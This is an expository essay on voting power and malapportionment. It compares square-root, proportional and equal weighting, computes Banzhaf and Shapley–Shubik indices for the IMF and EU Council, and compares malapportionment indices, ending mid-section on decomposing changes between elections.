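The assumption most likely to fail is that people vote independently. Grimmett compares three ways a proposal's popularity within a group might vary. In each, everybody votes yes with the same probability, but that probability can change between proposals.

| Probability of a yes vote | One person's chance of deciding, in a group of 1 million | Average winning margin |
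|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1 in 1,253 | 798 votes |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 votes |
| Either 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely | Practically zero | 333,000 votes |

When the probability that each person votes yes can be anything from 0 to 1, a person in a group of $n$ people has a $1/n$ chance of casting the deciding vote. Someone in a group nine times larger has a ninth of that chance, so equal influence requires each group to have power proportional to its size. When the probability is always 1/3 or 2/3, the chance shrinks exponentially as the group grows. No realistic allocation of power could make up for that, and comparing people's chances of casting the deciding vote stops being useful.

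In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the voting rule that produces the greatest total benefit. They show that a delegate's vote should be weighted by how many more people in the country are expected to support the delegate's position than oppose it. In their smallest example, three countries have 1, 1 and 3 people. Each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, and gains 1 if the preferred option wins or loses 1 otherwise. If votes are proportional to population, the third country decides everything, and the average total benefit is 1.5. With one vote per country, it rises to 1.75. The third country has three people, but they often disagree, so on average only 1.5 more of them support its position than oppose it.

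For large groups of independent voters, the average margin grows with the square root of population, so this approach also gives Penrose's weights. In the other two rows of the table, the margin grows in proportion to population, so the weights should too.

Barberà and Jackson also consider cases between these extremes by dividing each country into equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks vote independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach proportionality to the square root of population as the number of blocks grows. With blocks of a million people, countries of 1, 4 and 9 million would get weights of 1, 1.5 and about 2.5. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson suspect that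 the EU falls between the two models, since Luxembourg and Malta surely have more than one block each but fewer than the largest countries.

Voting weights can be judged by the total benefit they produce or by how equally they distribute it. Beisbart and Bovens (2007), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*, find that square-root weights do best on both standards when people's interests within a group are uncorrelated. When everyone in a group has the same interests, proportional weights produce the greatest total benefit, but equal weights distribute benefit most equally.

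Real groups are somewhere in between, but very little agreement is enough to produce nearly the same results as perfect agreement. Beisbart and Hartmann split what a person gains from a proposal into a part shared with the rest of the country and a personal part. Across a million people, the personal parts largely cancel out, and their average varies only a thousandth as much as one person's does. If the shared part varies even a hundredth as much as one person's personal part, it varies ten times as much as the average of the personal parts.

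Kurz, Maaser and Napel reach a similar conclusion about influence when the decision is a point on a scale, such as the size of a subsidy. They gave an early version of the argument in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) and published it in 2017 as *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. In their model, each delegate takes the position of the group's median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, and the body adopts the position of the weighted median delegate. A person's chance of being the median voter in a group of $n$ people is exactly $1/n$, so equal influence requires each delegate's chance of being pivotal to be proportional to population.

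If people's positions are independent, making a delegate pivotal in proportion to its group's population requires weights proportional to the square root of population, not to population itself. The median of a large group tends to be closer to the centre than the median of a small one. The delegate of a group four times larger is twice as likely to be in the middle, where the decision falls, so it needs only twice the votes to be pivotal four times as often.

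Now suppose that opinions within each group also shift together, some groups to the left and others to the right. Once these shifts are large compared with the random movement of the medians, the delegates of large groups no longer have an advantage in reaching the centre, and they need proportional weights to be pivotal often enough. The shifts can still be very small. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the smaller group could have a million people, the variance between groups is only about 0.002 percent of the variance within them. In simulations with the populations of 27 EU states, slight differences between states were enough to make it best to set each state's Shapley–Shubik index in proportion to its population. This rule also works for thresholds above half, whereas the square-root result requires a simple majority.

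Defenders of the square root can reply that a constitution shouldn't be based on today's pattern of agreement. Penrose conceded in 1952 that random voting doesn't match the facts as people usually understand them, but Felsenthal and Machover quote his defence that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict, which makes voting "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter". *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) likewise treats uncorrelated votes as a reasonable ideal for designing future rules. This position is coherent, but it depends on a choice to disregard correlations rather than on evidence that they are absent, and Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's 2004 test went against independence. Kurz and colleagues don't recommend a rule for the EU, though they think assuming independence needs special justification. They also suggest different weights for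 different subjects, perhaps square-root weights for competition policy and proportional ones for fisheries, where some countries have a coast and others don't.

Most of these results also assume that different groups' positions are independent. Barberà and Jackson note that without this assumption, the best rule may not have fixed weights, because one delegate's vote is evidence about what people in other countries want. Beisbart and Hartmann tried several patterns of dependence in simulations of the EU. When everybody within a country agreed and countries were independent, the exponent with the greatest total benefit was 1. Adding a tendency common to all countries lowered it to 0.66. When they instead divided the countries into two camps with opposed tendencies, it was again 1, the highest value they tried.

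### A larger share for smaller groups

Adding up benefits in this way treats every success as equally valuable, whether a person wins all the time or only half the time. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, assume instead that each further success is worth less to people who already win often. Total benefit is then greatest when weights rise less than proportionally with group size, even when people in the same group tend to agree.

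A 2012 manuscript of the paper illustrates this with one large country and many small ones. Suppose the large one has 6 million people and five small ones have a million each. People in the same country always agree, and the countries' positions are independent. With proportional votes, the large country has 6 of 11 votes and wins every time, while people in each small country win only when they happen to agree with it, which is half the time. If the large country has 4 of 9 votes instead, it loses whenever all five small countries oppose it, which happens on average once in 32 decisions. Its people then win 96.9 percent of the time, and people in the small countries win 53.1 percent of the time.

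Six million people have each lost 1 decision in 32 and five million have each gained one, so the total number of successes has fallen. The change is still an improvement if an extra success is worth more than about 20 percent more to someone who wins half the time than to someone who always wins. In general, the best weight for group $c$ is

$$w_c \propto n_c\,u'(p_c)$$

where $p_c$ is how often its people get their way and $u'(p_c)$ is the value to them of slightly more frequent success. If that value is the same for everybody, the weights are proportional. If it declines as success becomes more frequent, larger groups get less per person, because under the best rule they win at least as often as smaller ones.

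The argument assumes that each additional success is worth less than the one before, which isn't always true. Koriyama and colleagues mention military sanctions that work only if the body votes for them repeatedly, so that a later success is worth more than the first. Their result also requires countries to be independent of each other. If some countries always agree, the analysis should treat them as one large country, and the best weights for the separate countries need not be less than proportional.

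The benchmark is different when the body divides money. De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2022), in *“One Man, One Vote” Part 2*, assume that each territory shares its money equally among its residents and that an extra euro is worth less to people who already have more. Total benefit is then greatest when everybody gets the same amount, so each territory's budget should be proportional to its population. If budgets follow seats, the seats should be proportional too. This reasoning needs no assumption about correlated opinions, but it does require that the money go to things people use up individually. A territory that spends its budget on something all residents can enjoy at once may not need twice as much for twice the people.

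### Equal shares for every member

Koriyama and colleagues derive equal weights if the only aim is to help whoever wins least often. If each group is counted as one person, simple majority rule with equal votes gives the highest possible average success rate across groups, and every group has that same rate. No other rule can give every group a higher rate, because that would raise the average. In a body made up of only the groups of 1, 4 and 9 million, proportional votes would let the largest win every time and the others half the time. With equal votes, each group would win three decisions out of four.

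The drawback is that two groups with 5 million people between them can outvote a group of 9 million. How serious this is depends partly on whether the body exists to serve people or states. If its members are sovereign states that joined as equals, a state's population gives it no obvious claim to more votes. A body can also require two kinds of majority. Petróczy cites a 2006 proposal by Rapkin and Strand to require IMF decisions to have a majority of member states as well as a majority of the weighted votes.

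## Power calculated from the rules of the IMF and the EU Council

From 1958 to 1972, the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, took some of its decisions by weighted vote. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17:

$$[\,12;\ 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1\,]$$

Luxembourg's vote could never change a result, although Leech remarks that the country looked over-represented because it had a quarter of West Germany's votes. Luxembourg would have been critical only if the other members voting yes had exactly 11 votes, one short of the 12 needed. But the other members each had two or four votes, so their total was always even.

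Studies of this kind use only the voting weights and the threshold as evidence, so no record of how Luxembourg's ministers voted could refute the finding that its vote was useless. Belgium and the Netherlands gained most from this, since each had 11.8 percent of the votes but a normalised Banzhaf index of 14.3 percent.

The proof holds only for the plain 12-vote rule. For certain coal and steel provisions, the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* kept the same weights but required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. The three largest states then had enough votes but needed a fourth supporter, which could be Luxembourg.

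In 1973 Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined. The amended article in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gives Luxembourg 2 votes out of 58, with 41 needed. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but it gained some power. For example, the four largest states together had 40 votes, one too few, and Luxembourg could make up the difference. It was critical in 5 of the 256 ways the other eight could vote. This is called the paradox of new members, a name that *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) traces to a 1976 paper by Steven Brams and Paul Affuso.

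### Ordinary decisions at the IMF

The IMF's Board of Governors, its highest body, takes most decisions by simple majority and some important ones by 85 percent of the votes. Petróczy calculates the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent and compares it with their voting weights. These are some of the results, with shares in percent:

| Member | Share of votes | Share of power, threshold 50% | Power at 50% divided by votes | Share of power, threshold 85% |
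|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 23.26 | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 5.54 | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.49 | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.84 | 0.91 | 2.90 |
| India | 2.63 | 2.43 | 0.92 | 2.73 |
| Brazil | 2.22 | 2.05 | 0.92 | 2.58 |
| Bangladesh | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Under a simple majority, the United States has a larger share of the power than of the votes, and every other member's share of the power is about 8 to 10 percent smaller than its share of the votes. The half-sum index between power and votes therefore equals the American surplus, 6.8 percentage points. Leech found the same pattern in the 1999 data, when the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes and 25.40 percent of the power. Leech and Leech (2003) report that weighted voting also adds to American power at the World Bank.

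The cause is the same as for one large voter among many small ones, though the effect is weaker here. The other members hold 83.5 percent of the votes, and if each tosses a coin, their yes votes average about 42 percent. The United States decides the result whenever their yes votes land between 33.5 and 50 percent, which happens about three times in four because the range is centred on that average. A small member decides only near the two ends of the range, where totals are less common.

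Raising the threshold to 58 percent cuts the United States' chance of deciding by about a third and slightly raises a small member's chance. The United States now decides when the other members' yes votes total between 41.5 and 58 percent, which happens only about half the time. If the United States votes yes, a small member decides when the others supply about 41.5 percent, which is close to their most common total.

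At a threshold of 58 percent, the United States has 16.93 percent of the power, close to its share of the votes. Petróczy's Euclidean distance and maximal ratio are both smallest at this threshold, and the sum of absolute differences is smallest at 59 percent. The maximal ratio at 58 percent is 1.027, for Japan, so the half-sum index can't be more than about 1.4 points. The drawback is that fewer proposals pass. About half of all coalitions win under a simple majority, compared with 26.16 percent at a threshold of 58 percent and 23.28 percent at 59 percent.

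### The threshold at which power matches weight

There is also a formula for the best threshold, which *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* derives by treating the total of the yes votes as a bell curve:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

If every member votes by tossing a coin, the combined weight of the yes votes averages half the total, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The formula sets the threshold one standard deviation above half the total.

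A member is critical when the others' yes votes total an amount within a band just below the threshold, as wide as the member's own weight. The bell curve of the others' yes votes is narrower when the member left out is larger, which makes it taller in the middle and lower in the tails. Under a simple majority the band lies in the middle, so large members have more power than their weight suggests, while at a very high threshold it lies in the tail and they have less. One standard deviation from the middle, the two effects cancel and the curve is nearly straight, so a band twice as wide contains twice as many cases and power is proportional to weight.

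For the IMF, the formula gives 60.91 percent, two or three points more than Petróczy's calculated optimum. The bell curve is a good approximation only if the largest weight is far below $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. At the IMF that root is about 0.22 and the American weight is 0.165, so the condition fails, yet the formula is surprisingly close. It works better for bodies without a dominant member. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006), in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, gave the 25 states then in the EU votes proportional to the square roots of their populations. Each state's ratio of power to weight reached 1 at almost the same threshold, 62 percent.

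The optimal threshold changes whenever the weights do, which is awkward if the weights follow population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* suggests replacing the formula with $\tfrac{1}{2} + 1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, an average over random populations that depends only on the number of members $n$. For the 27 EU members of 2010, this gives 60.9 percent instead of 61.6. The paper also notes that the Shapley–Shubik index has no such optimum. The case for 58 percent at the IMF therefore depends on choosing the Banzhaf index, and so on assuming that governments vote independently.

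### A veto and a low index

When a proposal needs 85 percent of the votes, the United States can block it alone, because the other members have only 83.5 percent. Germany can't block a proposal alone, yet both countries have a power index of 2.90 percent.

The index combines two abilities that differ greatly at high thresholds. Leech separates them with Coleman's measures, the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. His 1999 figures, in percent, are:

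| Threshold | Coalitions that win | US: chance of deciding | US: power to prevent | US: power to initiate | Japan: power to prevent | Japan: power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 21.9 | 43.2 | 98.3 | 27.6 | 41.1 | 11.6 |
| 70 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 99.99 | 3.3 | 79.4 | 2.6 |
| 85 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.0012 | 99.8 | 0.0012 |

The chance of deciding is the absolute Banzhaf index. It equals the harmonic mean of the other two measures, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so it is close to zero whenever either measure is, even if the other is 100 percent. At a threshold of 85 percent, the United States could block any proposal that would otherwise pass, but under coin-toss voting only about one coalition in 80,000 wins. Almost every proposal fails whatever the United States does, and blocking a proposal that would have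 failed anyway does not count toward the index.

The normalised index shows only how the remaining power is shared. Few coalitions can win, and most of those have barely enough votes, so almost any large member could defeat them by leaving. Japan could have defeated 99.8 percent of them this way, and its normalised index is nearly the same as that of the United States.

This near-equality depends heavily on the assumption that members vote by coin toss. Governments usually look for support before bringing a proposal to an 85 percent vote. If every other member agrees, the United States can still stop the proposal, while Japan can't. Studies of these decisions should therefore report the veto separately. Leech acknowledges that the IMF rarely holds contested votes and prefers consensus, but he argues that the votes still matter because everyone involved knows how a ballot would go. That is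 plausible, but calculations from the rules can't test it.

John Maynard Keynes argued against the veto in 1943, when he led the British side in planning the IMF. The American plan required four-fifths of the votes for some major decisions, and the United States expected to have about a third. Keynes warned that the rule would limit American power to bring about changes as much as it would increase the power to stop them. Gold-producing countries, for example, might prevent the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. Leech's figures support his warning. American power to initiate action falls from 76.4 percent under a simple majority to almost nothing when a decision needs 85 percent of the votes.

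The United States got its veto, and in 1969 the threshold for these decisions rose from 80 to 85 percent so that the country could keep its veto while contributing a smaller share of the money and holding less voting weight.

### Changing the votes or the threshold

Leech would rather change the votes. He fixes the share of power $d$ that each member should have, starts from a guess at the weights $w$, and calculates the resulting Banzhaf indices $\beta(w)$. Members with too little power get more votes, members with too much get fewer, and the calculation repeats until the two match:

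$$w^{(p+1)} = w^{(p)} + \lambda\left(d - \beta\left(w^{(p)}\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ counts the rounds and $\lambda$ sets the size of each correction. Leech aimed to give each member a share of power equal to its 1999 share of the votes. The United States would need 14.06 percent of the votes to have 17.55 percent of the power under a simple majority, but 69.78 percent under an 85 percent threshold, so no single set of votes can meet the target under both rules. Leech recommends simple majorities for all decisions, which would remove the conflict. If the IMF adopted the lower figure but kept the 85 percent rule, the United States would fall below the 15 percent it needs for a veto, and it could use its current veto to block the change.

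Petróczy proposes changing the threshold rather than the votes, arguing that thresholds are usually easier to change. At the IMF this advantage is doubtful, because its founding treaty sets the special majorities. Leech also wants to make it easier for the body to act by letting more coalitions win, whereas a threshold of 58 percent lets fewer win.

Both calculations take members' existing shares of the votes as the target, so neither addresses drift. They correct a gap between weight and power that would exist even if the weights were up to date. With a threshold of 58 percent, China would have about 6 percent of the power, almost exactly its share of the votes but less than a third of its share of world output. Leech's procedure can be used just as easily with a different target, which is needed to close the gap between China's power and its share of output, while a new threshold would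 close it only by accident.

### Weights that follow population

The EU keeps its voting weights current by tying them partly to population. Under the Treaty of Nice, agreed in 2001, each state had a fixed number of votes negotiated by governments. Since November 2014, a proposal has needed the support of 55 percent of the states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every year, so a state's weight in the population test stays close to its current share without renegotiation. At the IMF, by contrast, changing the shares requires 85 percent of the votes. The EU's 55 percent requirement counts each state once, however much its population changes.

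A further clause requires at least four states to block a proposal. Researchers usually leave it out of their calculations because it changes the result for only about 21 of the 134 million possible coalitions.

Up-to-date weights don't make power proportional to population. Kovács and colleagues calculate both main indices for the present 27 members, with these results in percent:

| State | Population | Shapley–Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
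|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 18.14 | 12.21 |
| France | 15.18 | 13.60 | 10.08 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.64 | 6.21 |
| Belgium | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.74 |

Across all 27 states, the half-sum index between power and population is 21.6 points with the Banzhaf index and 7.7 with Shapley–Shubik. The Banzhaf index treats each state's vote as a coin toss, so usually about half the states vote yes, and one more state often matters only because it brings the count to 15, which Malta can do as well as Germany. The Shapley–Shubik index gives equal weight to every coalition size, including sizes well over 15, where only population can still decide the result.

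Whether a state appears to have too much power depends on the benchmark as much as on the index. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, compare the Shapley–Shubik index with population, because they think governments' preferences tend to be similar. Słomczyński and Życzkowski compare the Banzhaf index with the square root of population. They applied the same 55 and 65 percent thresholds to 27 states that included Britain but not Croatia, and found that the four largest states and the smallest ones had too much power, at the expense of those in between. Germany's share of power on the Banzhaf index was 2.3 percentage points above its square-root share, but it is now 6.6 points below its population share. A German minister could therefore cite the comparison with population, and a Spanish minister the comparison with its square root, as evidence that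 the rule treats their country unfairly.

Petróczy and Csató also vary the thresholds, from 51 to 80 percent of the population and from 11 to 20 states. Under the present rule, 13.2 percent of coalitions win. Lowering the population threshold tends to hurt large states, and lowering the number of states tends to hurt small ones, so the effects largely cancel out when both are lowered. With 61 percent of the population and 14 states, 20.8 percent of coalitions would win, and no state's power would change by more than 3.5 percent of its present value. With 57 percent and 13 states, 30.1 percent would win, and the largest change would be under 5.5 percent.

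In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed changing the thresholds from 55 percent of states and 65 percent of population to 60 percent for both, without examining the effect on voting power. A measure would then need the support of 17 of the 27 states, two more than now, so the share of possible coalitions that win would fall to 8.4 percent and power would shift strongly towards small states.

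### Enlargement

New members change every state's power even if the thresholds stay at 55 and 65 percent. Kovács and colleagues compare the present EU with two larger ones. The first adds Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, for 33 members. The second also adds Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, for 36. They use recent population figures, which are uncertain for Ukraine because of the war, and assume that all states vote separately unless they state otherwise.

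Admitting the six Balkan states would increase the EU's population by only 3.9 percent but raise the number of states needed to pass a proposal from 15 to 19. The largest members would lose power, and the smallest would gain some even though their share of the population would shrink, which is the same paradox of new members seen with Luxembourg. Rounding adds to the effect. Since 55 percent of 33 is 18.15, the rule requires 19 states, or 57.6 percent. In a union of 36 it would require 20, or 55.6 percent, the same proportion as today.

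With all nine new members, the population would be 14.5 percent larger, and every present member would lose power. Germany's Banzhaf index would fall from 12.21 to 10.08 percent and its Shapley–Shubik index from 18.14 to 15.62 percent. Ukraine, with 8 percent of the population, would be the fifth most powerful state on both indices, with 5.40 percent on the Banzhaf and 6.78 percent on the Shapley–Shubik.

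Kovács and colleagues also calculate the power of groups that might always vote together, in percent:

| Group and index | 27 members | 33 members | 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, Banzhaf | 18.35 | 13.98 | 14.59 |
| France and Germany, Shapley–Shubik | 41.09 | 37.00 | 33.28 |
| Six founding states, Banzhaf | 37.99 | 24.76 | 25.84 |
| Six founding states, Shapley–Shubik | 58.64 | 53.35 | 53.65 |

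Adding the last three members to a union of 33 would slightly help both groups on the Banzhaf index, but France and Germany would lose nearly four more points on the Shapley–Shubik index.

Voting as a bloc would seem to reduce France and Germany's power on the Banzhaf index but increase it on the Shapley–Shubik index. Their separate Banzhaf shares add up to 22.29 percent, compared with 18.35 percent for the bloc, while their separate Shapley–Shubik shares add up to 31.74 percent, compared with 41.09 percent for the bloc. The fall in the Banzhaf share is another effect of normalising. When two members merge, the pair's absolute Banzhaf index always equals the sum of their separate ones, so France and Germany's combined chance of deciding a result would stay the same. Their share falls because the other states' chances add up to more than before.

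The indices can also rank members differently in the EU Council, which can't happen in a body with a single set of weights. If Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, they would have more power than Germany on the Banzhaf index and less on the Shapley–Shubik index. The bloc counts as four states but has 14 percent of the EU's population, while Germany is one state with nearly 19 percent.

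## Population counts: indices of malapportionment

The EU Council can update its voting weights every year because a weight is only a number. Parliamentary seats are harder to adjust. Giving a growing city more seats requires taking them from another area or redrawing the boundaries, and legislators who benefit from the old map may not want to do either. Malapportionment is the resulting mismatch between districts' shares of the seats and their shares of the population.

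The usual measure is the half-sum index, with a district's share of the seats as the fixed share and its share of the population as the benchmark. It comes from Samuels and Snyder's *The Value of a Vote* (2001), which calculates it for the lower chambers of 78 countries and the upper chambers of 25.

Some countries elect part of a chamber in districts and the rest from a nationwide list. Nationwide seats can't be malapportioned, because every voter has the same say in filling them. An index for the whole chamber can include these seats by assigning each district a share of them equal to its share of the population. If districts fill 60 percent of the seats and the index for those seats alone is 0.10, the chamber's index is 0.06. Cutting the number of list seats would raise the chamber's index, even if every district kept its seats.

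Samuels and Snyder found more malapportionment in lower chambers elected from single-member districts, and in Africa and especially Latin America. Among upper chambers, malapportionment varied with federalism and country size. In *Distorted Democracies*, Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022) applied the same formula to newer data from 65 democracies, 13 of which had upper-chamber figures. The average was 0.06 for lower chambers and 0.26 for upper chambers. Many federations deliberately give small states extra seats in the upper chamber, so the higher figure partly measures distance from a benchmark that the founders rejected.

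The European Parliament also favours small states deliberately. Charvát (2015), in *Apportionment amongst Member States and the Value of a Vote*, calculated an index of 0.142 for the 2014 election, meaning that 107 of the 751 seats would have gone to different countries under strict proportionality. Malta had one member for every 71,000 people and France one for every 890,000. The allocation also broke the principle of degressive proportionality, though neither the index nor this comparison shows it. Germany, the largest state, had 841,000 people per member, fewer than France, Britain or Spain.

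### Two maps and four indices

Suppose a country elects four legislators from four districts, one each. Two proposed maps divide the population differently:

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seats | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of population, map 1 | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of population, map 2 | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

Four common indices disagree about which map is less equal:

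| Index | Map 1 | Map 2 | Less equal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-sum index | 0.15 | 0.16 | Map 2 |
| Largest-to-smallest ratio | 3.50 | 1.94 | Map 1 |
| Gallagher's least squares index | 0.132 | 0.113 | Map 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.16 | Map 1 |

The largest-to-smallest ratio divides the number of people per seat in the most crowded district by the number in the least crowded. (The maximal ratio used for the IMF compares one member's two shares instead.)

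The Gini coefficient comes from the study of incomes, and de Mouzon and colleagues adapt it to districts. Line up the country's people from the worst represented to the best, and plot their cumulative share of the seats against their cumulative share of the population. On map 1, the worst-represented 35 percent of people have 25 percent of the seats, the worst-represented 65 percent have 50, and the worst-represented 90 percent have 75. This is the Lorenz curve, which would be a straight diagonal if everybody were equally represented. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal:

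$$G = 1 - \sum_k (B_k - B_{k-1})(W_k + W_{k-1})$$

Here $B_k$ and $W_k$ are the cumulative shares of population and seats after $k$ districts. For map 1, the sum is $0.35 \times 0.25 + 0.30 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 1.25 + 0.10 \times 1.75 = 0.80$, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.20.

The half-sum index is the widest vertical gap between the same curve and the diagonal. That gap is 15 points on map 1 and 16 on map 2, but on map 1 it stays that wide over a long stretch, so the area between the curve and the diagonal is larger. The indices can rank the two maps in opposite orders because the maps' curves cross. If one curve lay above the other throughout, the half-sum index, the Gini coefficient and the largest-to-smallest ratio could not give opposite rankings. De Mouzon and colleagues compared curves for the US Electoral College and for French parliamentary and local elections, and found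 few crossings that mattered. Opposite rankings may therefore be less common on real maps than this invented pair suggests.

### What a good index should do

An index should be zero only when seats match population exactly, and it should use the figures for every district. The largest-to-smallest ratio fails the second test because it uses only the two extremes. Taagepera and Grofman (2003), in *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility*, judged 19 indices by 12 criteria. On balance they preferred Gallagher's index but called its advantages over the half-sum index small and debatable.

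One of the criteria is Dalton's principle of transfers, which also comes from research on incomes. If a seat moves from a better-represented district to a worse-represented one, without simply reversing their positions, the index should fall. Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya (2021), in *Malapportionment in Space and Time*, test this on four states with 1,000, 4,000, 15,000 and 80,000 people and six seats between them. The smallest and largest states always have one seat each, and the two in the middle share the other four. Their example covers the half-sum index, the ratio and a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence; the same data also give values for the other two indices:

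| Seats for the states with 4,000 and 15,000 people | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-sum index | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Largest-to-smallest ratio | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Gallagher's least squares index | 0.565 | 0.522 | 0.531 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.727 | 0.695 | 0.663 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.110 | 1.022 | 0.989 |

The half-sum index stays the same because both states have more than their proportional share of seats in all three columns. Gallagher's index falls and then rises. In the last step, people per seat go from 2,000 and 7,500 to 4,000 and 5,000, which is clearly more equal. But the states' excesses over their proportional shares of seats go from 1.76 and 1.10 to 0.76 and 2.10, which is less equal. Taagepera and Grofman noticed this ambiguity in Dalton's principle, which doesn't specify whether the better-represented member is the one with more excess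 seats or the one with more seats relative to its population.

Koppel and Diskin (2009), in *Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment*, rewrote the principle to remove the ambiguity, set out a formal list of properties, and showed that a measure based on the cosine satisfies them all. The measure treats the two sets of shares as vectors and uses the angle between them. *Against cosine distance as a measure of disproportionality* (Hanretty, 2024) shows that the result can change even when the mismatch does not. Suppose four parties with 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of the votes win 10, 5, 2 and 1 percent of the seats, and every other party gets exactly its share. The cosine distance is 0.026 if there are two other parties of equal size and 0.050 if there are four, while the half-sum index is 0.12 in both cases. Applied to districts, the cosine measure could therefore indicate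 drift when a correctly represented province is divided in two.

Kamahara and colleagues consider it a defect that some transfers don't change the half-sum index. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot give a simple argument for the opposite view in *A characterization of two disproportionality and malapportionment indices*: moving a seat between two over-represented districts does nothing for the under-represented ones. They prove that only the half-sum index, or a fixed multiple of it, is unchanged by such transfers and also meets three other conditions. Multiplying every district's seats by the same number must leave the index unchanged. The index must rise linearly as seats move away from proportionality in a given direction. And if one seat moves away from a perfectly proportional allocation, the increase must be the same whatever the populations are.

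They doubt some of these properties themselves. The last one treats a district that gets 99 seats instead of 100 like a district that gets none instead of one. Under the first, if a district has half the population, giving it 400 of 600 seats scores the same as giving it two of three, although three seats can't be divided equally. Arredondo, Martínez-Panero and colleagues propose indices that count only the misallocated seats beyond the number that is unavoidable because seats can't be split. Bouyssou and colleagues don't think there is a single best index, and suggest that small and large countries probably need different ones.

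The half-sum index and the Kullback–Leibler divergence usually rank countries similarly. Kamahara and colleagues found a strong correlation between them across 408 elections, whereas the largest-to-smallest ratio correlated with neither. The choice between the two indices matters more for finding out where malapportionment comes from.

### One snapshot or several

Samuels and Snyder's data cover one election per country, held between 1986 and 1999. Some later researchers used these values for other years as well, as if malapportionment barely changed. Kamahara and colleagues assembled figures for 440 elections in 112 countries between 1925 and 2017 and found that it changes a great deal in some countries, so an analyst can't infer a country's trend from one election. India didn't redraw its boundaries between 1977 and 2004, and malapportionment rose steadily. Canada redraws its boundaries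 periodically, so malapportionment builds up and then falls. In Australia, it dropped abruptly around the reforms of 1983 and 1984, which created an independent electoral commission.

The US Senate is a convenient case to follow over several censuses, because every state has two seats whatever its population. Since Hawaii joined in 1959, each of the 50 states has had 2 percent of the seats, so any change in an index comes from the population. The census counts give these results, leaving out Washington, D.C., which has no senators:

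| | 1960 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-sum index | 0.366 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Largest state's population divided by smallest's | 74 | 66 | 69 |
| New York's share of population | 9.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Pennsylvania's share | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| California's share | 8.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Texas's share | 5.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Florida's share | 2.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

The gap is very large, but the half-sum index shows almost no drift in sixty years because individual states' gains and losses happen to cancel out in the total. New York was 7.4 points short of its proportional share in 1960 and is now 4.1 points short, while Florida's shortfall has grown from 0.8 points to 4.5.

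### Separating the causes

Most countries allocate seats in two stages. They first divide the seats among provinces or states, and then divide each province into districts. Either stage can produce inequality, and the half-sum index can't separate them neatly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can:

$$D_0 = \sum_i b_i \ln\frac{b_i}{w_i} = \sum_j b_j \ln\frac{b_j}{w_j} + \sum_j b_j D_j$$

In the first sum, $b_i$ and $w_i$ are district $i$'s shares of population and seats. The next sum has the same form but uses provinces $j$ instead of districts. $D_j$ is the divergence within province $j$, calculated from each district's share of the province's people and seats. (The measure becomes infinite if a district with people has no seats.)

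Suppose that on map 1, districts 1 and 3 form one province and districts 2 and 4 another. The provinces have 60 and 40 percent of the people and two seats each. The total divergence is 0.081, of which 0.020 comes from dividing the seats between the provinces, 0.008 from the boundary inside the first province and 0.052 from the boundary inside the second. (The parts add up to 0.081 before rounding.) A reformer should therefore start by redrawing the boundary inside the second province. The half-sum index is 0.10 between the provinces and a weighted average of 0.15 within them, which adds up to 0.25, but the index for the whole map is only 0.15.

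Kamahara and colleagues applied this decomposition to the US House of Representatives. Inequality fell sharply in the 1960s after the "one person, one vote" court rulings, a change historians call the reapportionment revolution. They found that almost all of the fall came from fairer district boundaries within states, as the division of seats among the states was already roughly equal.

The change between two elections can be split up too, provided the number of provinces stays the same:

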